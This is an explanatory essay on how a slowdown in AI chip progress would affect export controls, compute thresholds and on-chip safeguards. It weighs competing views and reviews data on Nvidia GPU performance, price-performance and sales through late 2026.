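# How slowing hardware progress would affect the governability of AI chips

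## AI chips, how they are governed, and what a hardware slowdown means

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. Since about 2022, governments have tried to steer AI partly through this hardware. They restrict who may buy it, attach legal duties to models trained with large amounts of computing power, and consider proposals for checks built into the chips. Most of these tools were developed while each new generation of chips soon made the last one obsolete, but chips may not keep improving at that pace.

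### What an AI chip does, and why one is not enough

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer handles varied instructions, largely one after another. An AI chip is less versatile but does one kind of work faster. It carries out huge numbers of identical multiplications and additions at once, and it uses less precise numbers, so each calculation takes fewer transistors, the tiny switches that make up every chip. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times more efficient than CPUs at AI work. It also found that using older AI chips instead of newer ones raised overall costs at least tenfold, largely through electricity. Much of the case for controlling chips rests on that gap between generations, which shrinks if new chips improve less on old ones.

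Specialists use the word "compute" for both computing power and the amount of calculation done with it. They usually count the latter in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes far too many operations for a single chip. The US government once set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so one H100 would need about 3,000 years to complete a training run of that size. Ten thousand would need about four months, and longer in practice, because real workloads rarely run at a chip's rated speed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, whereas a handful can run the finished model. This difference is why most proposals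 for governing chips concentrate on training.

Developers pay for clusters of this size because more compute has reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months over 13 years, a 350-million-fold rise. Over a comparable period, GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips.

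### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost, but chips cannot. Sastry and colleagues argue that this lets governments control AI more effectively through chips than through any other input. They describe AI hardware as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain as concentrated.

AI chips are detectable mostly because training clusters are so large. A cluster fills an industrial building, draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and needs a cooling plant to match. Epoch AI is a private research group with no power to inspect sites, but by September 2026 the database described in its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. However, the outside of a building does not reveal what the chips are computing, and a determined owner could put them underground.

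Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer and an owner can cut off a user. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also targets companies that rent chips in a third country when they cannot buy them, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A licence could not restrict a published algorithm as effectively, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Some excluded buyers still get chips through smuggling. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* is that smuggled hardware made up roughly a third of China's AI compute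 at the end of 2025.

Anyone with a datasheet can quantify a chip. US export rules do so with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out as a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. TPP is therefore peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800. So does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a designer cannot raise TPP just by switching to shorter numbers. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000.

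The installed stock of a country, or of the world, is all the AI chips in working use there at a given time, weighted by their computing power. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. These figures are theoretical, and two chips with equal scores can perform quite differently in practice because their memory and networking differ.

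One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Generations of manufacturing technology are called process nodes and have labels such as 7 nm or 5 nm. These labels no longer match the size of features on the chip, but a smaller number still indicates a more advanced process. Because so few factories operate at the advanced nodes, Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. Huawei, which US controls cut off from TSMC, has its chips made elsewhere and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

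### Three families of tools

Export controls ban the sale of chips above a set performance level to certain countries, or require a licence for it. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. It also restricts the machines and memory that a rival would need to make its own chips. The main threshold is now a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. However, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider case by case whether China may buy chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. These thresholds work best if the frontier keeps moving, because a chip that a rival may buy today will then look weak in a few years, and a country cut off from new chips will fall further behind each year. The Bureau's 2025 text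 raises one allowance, for chips without high-bandwidth memory, from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which makes sense only if ordinary chips keep gaining transistors.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model falls under a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Each chip generation makes compute cheaper, so a threshold that at first covers only the richest developers later covers many more, unless someone raises it. If a dollar buys twice the computation every two and a half years, the chips for a given training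 run cost a sixteenth as much after ten years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU can update its threshold but has no automatic formula for doing so. Better algorithms also weaken thresholds, probably faster than cheaper chips do, and slower hardware progress would not by itself stop this. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year.

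Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a chip that report, verify or limit its use. One of the more ambitious proposals is a tamper-resistant meter that would count a chip's operations and halt it at a licensed limit. No working prototype exists. Ansari relays an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. The estimate assumes rapid turnover. Manufacturers would put the meter in new chips, so its reach depends on how soon new chips make up most of the installed stock. That happens quickly at the recent pace of growth. According to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. If growth flattened, authorities would have to wait longer or retrofit chips already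 in use.

### Four things that can slow down

A hardware slowdown is a lasting fall in the yearly rate at which AI chips improve. People who discuss a slowdown may mean any of four quantities, which do not necessarily change together.

Transistor density is the number of transistors a process node can fit into a square millimetre. For half a century, engineers doubled the number on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. CSET reported in 2020 that each doubling was taking longer, because transistors had shrunk to a few atoms across and the cost of shrinking them further kept rising.

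Performance per chip, the number of operations one chip completes per second, can keep rising after density stalls. Designers can use number formats with fewer bits. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, but common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further cuts. Designers can also join several pieces of silicon in one package and sell the result as a single chip. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such rates will last, because so much of the gain came from methods like these.

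Price-performance is the computing performance a chip provides per dollar, adjusted for inflation. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship but delivered seventeen times the computation per dollar. A price cut would raise price-performance without any new technology, and a shortage could lower it. Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays close to manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

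The fourth quantity is the total computing power the industry produces each year, which is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the largest machines grew about 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. If chips had stopped improving, the growth in their number would still have raised the machines' performance by 60% a year.

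Price-performance can stall while total output grows. Suppose that a chip in year 1 performs one unit of computation and costs $30,000, and that its successor performs 1.5 units and costs $45,000. Suppose also that every chip stays in use.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of a new chip (units) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Price of a new chip | $30,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Units bought per $30,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
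| Buyers' total spending | $30 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Chips produced | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Computing power produced (units) | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Installed stock at year's end (units) | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million |
| Share of the stock produced that year | 100% | 75% | 43% |

In year 2, a dollar buys no more computing power than before, but buyers spend three times as much, so the amount of computing power produced triples. In year 3, spending levels off and annual production stops growing. The total stock of computing power keeps growing, but that year's chips make up less than half of it, so a safeguard introduced in those chips would be missing from most of the world's computing power.

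Something close to year 2 has already happened. From early 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose by only about 6% a year in Epoch AI's data. Over the same period, quarterly spending on the chips in its sample rose from about $3.8 billion to about $27 billion, and the computing power bought each quarter rose more than sevenfold. Later, the reverse happened. Chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024, but growth in new computing capacity had slowed from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. In both periods, someone tracking only price-performance or only computing capacity would have misjudged the other.

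The distinction matters because each tool depends on a different quantity. A TPP limit depends on performance per chip, and the cost of reaching a compute threshold depends on price-performance. How quickly a hardware check spreads depends on new chip output relative to the installed stock. Transistor density affects all of these less directly, and it also affects how hard it is for a latecomer to manufacture competitive chips. A slowdown could therefore strengthen one tool while weakening another, and the question is whether it would make AI chips more or less governable on balance. Chips are more governable when an authority can more easily find and count them, restrict their use, and verify how they are used.

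## Three views: easier to govern, harder to govern, or little changed

Few people have asked directly how slower hardware progress would affect the governance of AI chips. Those who come closest were mostly discussing whether China could catch up in chipmaking, and their remarks support the view that a slowdown would make chips harder to govern. The other two views, that chips would become easier to govern or that little would change, draw on writers who assumed fast hardware progress or wrote about other topics. Applying their premises to a slowdown is an inference that some of them might not accept.

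The camps also want different things from chip rules. Some want to prevent most people from getting a dangerous capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, for as long as possible, so they care about the absolute level of capability. Others want one country to stay ahead of another, so they care about relative capability. Sastry and colleagues think the damage that cheaper compute does to governance depends largely on which goal matters more.

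### Easier to govern

People who worry about AI reaching a fixed level of capability have reason to dislike hardware progress, because it keeps making that level cheaper to reach. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that chip rules may be useful only briefly. According to the episode summary, better algorithms might within a decade or two let a home computer do training that once took a specialised supercomputer. Heim was a little more hopeful and expected compute rules to keep working for some more years, because the compute used for frontier training had grown faster than anything that reduced the compute a given model needs.

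According to a 2023 primer on chip rules from AI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by BlueDot, developers need fewer and less sophisticated chips each year to train a model of a given capability, because both algorithms and chips improve. Powerful chips also get cheaper and end up in personal computers, where regulators would find them harder to reach, both logistically and politically. Chip rules can therefore work only for a time. The primer argues that this time is still worth having, because developers could use the first models with advanced hacking skills to strengthen defences before everyone has such a model. It leaves open whether the defenders would finish soon enough.

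Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this process into a simple model. The performance *p* of an AI model depends on the investment *i* in training compute, in dollars:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts dollars into operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

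The paper illustrates the two effects with three developers whose budgets stay constant: a large investor, a company of moderate means and an individual. At first none can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor's models are well beyond X and it has probably discovered other capabilities. If X is dangerous, governments can use the time before the other developers reach it to test the leading models, build defences, or restrict other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment.

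Slower hardware progress would lengthen that time. Pilz and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their model. Let *a* be the number of times a year that better algorithms halve the cost of reaching X, and *h* the number of times that cheaper chips do. A developer with a smaller budget then waits this long after the leader:

waiting time in years = log₂(leader's budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ (a + h)

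Suppose the leader spends $100 million on an AI system and a smaller group can spend $1 million. If better algorithms halve the cost of building an equally capable system every year and better chips halve it every two years, the group can afford one after about 4.4 years. If chips stop getting cheaper, it has to wait about 6.6 years. In this example, the slowdown gives governments about two more years to prepare, but the figures are invented and the gain depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

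Slower hardware progress would help a pause in AI development in the same way. Pilz and colleagues consider an agreement among leading developers to stop at a dangerous capability, and they expect the access effect to let more and more outsiders reach that capability. If chips improved more slowly, fewer outsiders would reach it in any given year. Proposals to deliberately slow chip progress rest on similar reasoning.

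Slower progress would also keep dangerous training runs visible. Sastry and colleagues say compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using that much compute requires a large data centre. They think hardware and software progress together erode all three conditions, though they add that nobody knows how long the trends will last. If chips stopped improving, a training run of a given size would still need about as many chips, as much electricity and as large a building as it does now. Sastry and colleagues also advise leaving consumer hardware unregulated, but they worry that gaming chips may one day be good enough, when linked in large numbers, to do what the rules are supposed to prevent. Their advice would stay workable for longer if gaming chips improved more slowly too, which a slowdown in data-centre chips alone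 would not guarantee.

Slower hardware progress would give regulators and engineers more time. Sastry and colleagues recommend that officials review every threshold and list of controlled chips at least once a year, because an outdated rule can be too strict as well as too loose. Missing a review does less harm when chips change little in the meantime. Engineering secure chips takes even longer. Barnett wants chip monitoring that can withstand attack by a state, and regards the present work as prototypes and demonstrations. Heim, in the interview, reminded enthusiasts that the iPhone's security took years of work, and that anyone reinventing security from scratch is likely to get it wrong. A design that takes five years to make secure is more useful if the chips it was meant for still matter when it is ready.

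Pilz and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the argument. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or a thief steals them, the capability spreads at once and others can use it without paying for training. The cost of training then no longer protects anybody. A hardware slowdown would still limit how many copies a small group could run, but that is much weaker protection.

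### Harder to govern

The same model can support the opposite conclusion. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, points beyond which better AI models are no more useful for a task. Software has read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so extra efficiency barely helps the leaders but still helps everyone behind them, until they all reach the same level. Similarly, if a leading chipmaker's products stop improving, its rivals can catch up. This analogy goes beyond what Pilz and colleagues wrote, and it is imperfect because a country with the best chips can still buy more of them. But it explains why people who want to preserve a lead see a slowdown as bad news.

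An export control hurts a country only if the chips it can still get are a poor substitute. In a 2020 CSET report, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann traced the high cost of using older chips to their larger transistors, which switch more slowly and use more energy. They concluded that developing frontier AI without state-of-the-art chips was close to impossible. In *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), Khan added the cost of making the chips and compared old and new chips over three years, which he took to be a typical working life. He recommended that the United States and its allies use their advantage in state-of-the-art chips while they had it, since he thought it might not last.

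Khan's definition of "state of the art" included the four most advanced generations of manufacturing technology, some of them five years old. His case rests on a gap of several generations, so last year's chip could still be useful. If new generations arrived half as often, that gap would take twice as long to open, and a chip bought today would remain an acceptable substitute for twice as long.

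This is an inference from Khan and Mann's premises, as they did not say that slowing hardware progress would weaken export controls. They knew that Moore's Law was slowing, and concluded that specialised AI chips would displace general-purpose ones because designers could no longer count on smaller transistors to make every chip faster.

Ben Thompson did say something close to that in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, written when the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. He argued that the chip ban makes sense only if Moore's Law continues, because chips five or ten years later will then be so much faster and cheaper that the gap with China widens. He thought the newest manufacturing processes had put progress back on track, and he did not predict that Moore's Law would end. He also thought China could not follow without the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines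 it was unable to buy. But a reader who accepts his condition and expects Moore's Law to end can conclude that the ban does not make sense.

If hardware progress slows, chips that governments have already lost track of could stay useful for longer. An owner normally replaces an old chip once its electricity costs more per calculation than buying and running a new chip would. If new chips are hardly better, the old one may break before that happens. A buyer who can't get new chips because of export controls has reason to keep running old ones as long as the work is worth the electricity, which it often will be where electricity is cheap. AI Safety Fundamentals warns that a rich state could already train advanced models on large numbers of older chips. In the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 to China, IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that this previous-generation chip would remain highly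 useful for frontier work throughout 2026.

Barnett worries that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI will stockpile chips beforehand, and that smuggled chips will leave no records that could be used to find them. He thinks the wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. He does not discuss how fast chips improve, but the problem he describes is worse if they improve slowly. A hidden stockpile loses most of its relative value within a few years when each generation is far better than the last, but keeps its value under a slowdown. Second-hand chips also keep their value in a slowdown, and they may pass through several owners before anyone thinks of registering them.

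Several people in the chip industry think a slowdown could help latecomers catch up. In Nikkei Asia's *The great nanometer chip race*, Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research and development at TSMC, says it will probably give those who are behind, such as China, the opportunity to do so. Wu Hanming of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said much the same at a conference in Nanjing, according to the journalist Iris Deng. Yukio Sakamoto, a veteran Japanese chip executive, told Nikkei Asia (2020) that latecomers now had a better chance of catching the leaders, though he was not a neutral observer, having just joined a Chinese company to start a memory-chip business. Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink, quoted in TechNode (2021), thought China could leave the race and concentrate on whatever comes after present chip technology. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the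 ACM*, suggests a cheaper option, arguing that specialised chips made on an old 12 nm process can outperform 7 nm and 5 nm technology at deep learning.

All of this concerns competition in chipmaking, so any conclusion about governability is an inference, though a short one. Authorities can count and restrict AI chips partly because a few firms make nearly all of them, and a competitive Chinese industry would be outside that group. Such an industry might not emerge. South China Morning Post's *Can China innovate itself into a lead in the chip industry* quotes Xin Yang, an analyst at a Chinese bank, who thought it wrong to expect a Chinese lead as Moore's Law slows, because the United States was also ahead in the newer semiconductor materials. However, a rival can weaken export controls without taking the lead if its chips are good enough.

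The last part of the case is that a slowdown would delay the spread of safeguards built into chips. Barnett proposes that governments require the next generation of AI chips to prove their location continuously or stop working. Few buyers would choose this feature for its own sake, but they would accept it to get much better chips. A slowdown would remove that reason. Buyers with something to hide could keep their existing chips or buy used ones and lose very little, and even honest owners would be in no hurry to replace working hardware.

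### Little changed

Both arguments assume that chip generations matter a great deal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this. It argues that US policy's focus on hardware is outdated, for three reasons. Smugglers and resellers get around the controls, much as brokers got around controls on spyware. Developers improve models through better algorithms and design, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with synthetic data and more efficient use of memory. Countries also compete over how quickly their economies adopt AI, and smaller models on ordinary chips may be enough for that.

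Chatham House does not discuss a hardware slowdown, but one can infer from its argument that if the best chips matter less than policymakers think, how fast they improve also matters less. Chatham House objects to relying on chips alone, but it accepts that export controls have limited the computing resources of Chinese companies. It wants governments to combine these controls with compute thresholds and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

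Algorithmic progress is the main reason to expect little change. In the earlier example, algorithms halved the cost of reaching Capability X once a year, and stalled chips delayed the smaller group by more than two years. If algorithms instead halved the cost three times a year, the group would wait about 1.9 years if chips kept improving and about 2.2 years if they stopped. A complete halt in hardware progress would then give governments roughly four more months. Whether this is realistic depends on the actual rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

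Developers have other ways to get more from the same chips. Ansari calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance, and lists several methods that a training threshold does not catch. A developer can let a finished model work on each question for longer, train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which needs only a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used a single GPU to fine-tune away the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They also note that some specialised biological models need far less compute than a general-purpose one. Rules aimed at large clusters would miss such a model if it were dangerous, whether or not chips improve.

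A hardware slowdown would probably have little effect on algorithmic research, judging by *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper analysed how limits on compute would affect such research and found that only very tight ones would slow it dramatically. A hardware slowdown is milder than a limit, since laboratories could still buy more chips. Someone who thinks a slowdown would make chips easier to govern could still argue that it would slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. Sastry and colleagues consider compute a possibly significant driver of that progress.

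Barnett's list of dangers supports the same view. He identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including distributed training across many small clusters, the release of a dangerous model, lobbying by AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Three concern hardware, specifically whether governments can find the chips, track new production and trust the monitoring. He evidently did not think chip progress needed its own entry, though he could still agree that faster chips make several of these problems worse. He did include continued algorithmic progress, which he rates almost impossible to reverse.

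Spending may also matter more than chip quality. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls are primarily about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. It says they are meant to widen the gap in total compute by restricting China's supply while the United States and its partners build up theirs. If chips stopped improving, the United States could still widen that gap by building more data centres, and China could still narrow it by making more chips. The outcome would still depend heavily on money and electricity.

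The timing of advances in AI may matter more than whether hardware progress slows. ICLE, a law and economics centre, describes a dispute over chip controls that depends on whether decisive advances in AI come before China has built its own chip industry. If they come soon, controls may work however chips develop afterwards. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have its own manufacturing by then, and the controls will have cost American firms revenue and sped up their competitors' development. A hardware slowdown could shift these dates somewhat, but it gives someone confident of either scenario little reason to change their mind.

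Enforcement depends mostly on political will. Chatham House reports that President Trump's administration scrapped the previous government's rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, and later relaxed controls on the H200 while putting a 25 per cent tariff on it. Meanwhile, Congress worked on a bill to make companies verify where their chips are. Allies and manufacturers had to plan around all of this at once. Such reversals can move a limit further in a month than chip progress does in a year, and the pace of chip progress does not determine how many inspectors a customs office has.

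The weak point of this view is its assumption that better algorithms make chips less important. Everyone can use a published algorithm, including whoever has the most chips, so a better algorithm often makes every chip that runs it more valuable. DeepSeek did well with limited hardware and would presumably have done better with more. If algorithms keep improving while chips do not, a hidden cluster of old chips also becomes more capable every year, so it matters more how long those chips remain in use.

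### The questions that divide them

A slowdown could make it easier to keep a capability rare and at the same time harder to keep a rival behind, so two of the views may be right about different goals. Where they do conflict, they mostly disagree about facts:

- **Is AI hardware progress slowing, and by which measure?** Both the hopes and the fears about a slowdown presuppose one. A stall in transistor density that leaves price-performance rising would satisfy neither side's premises in full.

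- **How long do AI chips stay in use?** Khan and Mann's argument needs old chips to become uneconomic. If owners already run them for many years, slower progress has less left to change, and if they discard them early, it matters why.

- **What makes training cheaper?** The easier-to-govern view needs cheaper chips to account for a good part of the fall. If algorithms account for nearly all of it, compute thresholds will erode at about the same rate after a slowdown.

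- **What happened when chips improved quickly?** The United States limited exports of powerful computers in the 1990s, while ordinary computers were improving very fast. If that progress is what undermined the limits, a slower pace should make such limits last longer.

- **Would export limits still keep a gap open?** Thompson's condition implies that they would not. The answer may depend on whether the limit stays at a fixed performance level or moves with the best available chip, and on whether the leading country can make up in numbers what it loses in quality.

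- **Would chip production spread or become more concentrated?** Chiang and Wu expect followers to catch up. But a slowdown might also come from rising costs, which could drive out all but the richest manufacturers and leave authorities with fewer factories to watch.

- **How fast can verification reach chips already in use?** The fear about safeguards assumes that they arrive only in new chips. If engineers can add reliable checks to old ones, slow replacement is much less of a problem.

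- **Could governments slow chip progress on purpose?** A deliberate slowdown would need cooperation from the few countries that make advanced chips and their tools, and a country that stayed out might gain the most from it.

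## Whether AI hardware progress is slowing

In late 2026, AI chips were still improving fast by the measures that matter most to buyers and export officials, but transistor density was improving much more slowly. Chip designers had made up the difference in other ways, some of which they cannot repeat.

### Performance per chip

The most thorough data on individual chips come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, in which Del Sozzo and three colleagues at MIT compiled the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. For each specification they fitted an exponential curve:

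Y = α × e^(βt)

Here *t* is the year and β sets the growth rate, so the quantity doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years. The last two doubling times below follow from the published growth rates.

| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit performance | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth (speed of access) | 23% | 3.41 years |
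| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | about 15 years |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | 41% | about 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | about 9 years |

The performance figures are theoretical peaks, at clock speeds a chip can hold only briefly. A curve of this kind also has a single growth rate for the whole period, so it can't show whether growth has slowed. A rough check is to compare the H100 of 2022 with Nvidia's latest chip, Rubin, which began shipping in autumn 2026. In the table, the figures for Rubin are Nvidia's specifications, and those for the 2025 chip in between come from Del Sozzo and colleagues. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a die is a single piece of silicon.

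| | H100 (2022) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit petaflops | 1 | about 2.25 | 4 |
| 8-bit petaflops | 2 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit petaflops | no 4-bit mode | 14 | 35 |
| TPP | about 16,000 | 56,000 | 140,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 270 | 288 |
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 from four years earlier. The long-run rate would have made it seven times as fast. Rubin has two dies where the H100 has one, so each die is only about twice as fast. Transistors per die also roughly doubled. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, or 168 billion per die, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), and the H100 has 80 billion on a die of about the same size. Density therefore took about four years to double, twice as long as under Moore's Law.

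Progress has been much faster at 8 bits, where Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100. TPP, the US government's measure, rose by about 72% a year between the two chips, faster than the long-run trend. On earlier chips, halving the length of the numbers doubled the speed, but Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, because Nvidia designed it around short numbers. The TPP formula is supposed to make number length irrelevant, but it no longer fully does. Based on its 16-bit speed alone, Rubin's TPP would be 64,000.

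Whether Rubin is evidence of a slowdown depends on how well developers can train and run models with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Nvidia evidently expects them to do both, since it lists a 4-bit speed for training as well as for running models. Nvidia's launch figure of 50 petaflops, which SiliconANGLE reported as five times Blackwell's, makes Rubin look faster still because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when at least half of the numbers are zero. Without sparsity, Rubin is two and a half times as fast as Blackwell Ultra.

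### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total TPP of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell widely count for more. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, price-performance grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It was almost flat until mid-2024, while buyers spent mostly on H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to the Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for nearly four-fifths of spending.

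Three years with only one change of generation are a weak basis for a trend. Data ending in mid-2024 would have shown a severe slowdown. Epoch AI also makes a longer comparison, between Blackwell Ultra and Nvidia's P100 from 2016. Blackwell Ultra costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Performance per dollar therefore rose 49% a year over nine years, the same as the recent rate, so by this measure progress has not slowed.

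Del Sozzo and colleagues report a lower figure for performance per dollar, 41% a year. They count each model once however many Nvidia sold, and they go back to 2007. They also use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, and Epoch AI's figure falls to 45% without that adjustment. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to Blackwell Ultra also shrinks to about 21-fold, or 41% a year, if measured at 16 bits instead of by TPP. The two results are therefore compatible, and 41% is within Epoch AI's interval.

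Both depend on unreliable price data. Large customers negotiate prices privately, and Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they could not find prices for them. Epoch AI assigns most chips one representative price for their whole sales run.

The MIT paper does dispute two older Epoch AI studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found 16-bit performance per chip growing by only 36% a year. Those studies covered 170 devices, some seldom used, from many makers, and treated tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, separately from a chip's ordinary processing units. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.6-fold a year, or 60%, is close to the MIT figure of 62%.

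Higher prices may slow progress for a while. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers have heard that servers shipped from early 2027 will in many cases cost over 15% more because of expensive memory, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). A 15% rise in chip prices with no change in performance would cancel about four months of progress at the recent rate. But Rubin offers 2.5 times Blackwell Ultra's TPP about a year and a half later, so Nvidia could charge roughly a third more per chip and still match the 49% trend.

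Competition could instead push prices down. Fortune reports that Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so production costs are only a quarter of its prices. Nvidia could halve its prices, which would double price-performance, and still cover those costs. It has lost enough of its hardware lead to make some price pressure plausible. In 2017 its best chip was about five times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit precision, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia's software still protects its position, however.

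### Computing power sold

The total amount of computing power sold is the only measure on which growth has clearly slowed. Sales grew sixfold in 2023 because buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and that pace was never likely to last. The amount sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, which still means doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. In some of the data, growth appears to have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found that this further slowdown was not statistically significant and might be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

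Later figures fit the idea of a lull. Rubin brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue the following quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At the start of December, Nvidia said it was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). At 72 chips per rack, that is about 630,000 H100-equivalents a month.

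The total computing power of Google's chips has grown about as fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so most of the increase came from making more chips. Total output can also stall for reasons unrelated to chip quality, such as a shortage of memory or electricity.

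### Where the gains come from, and which can run out

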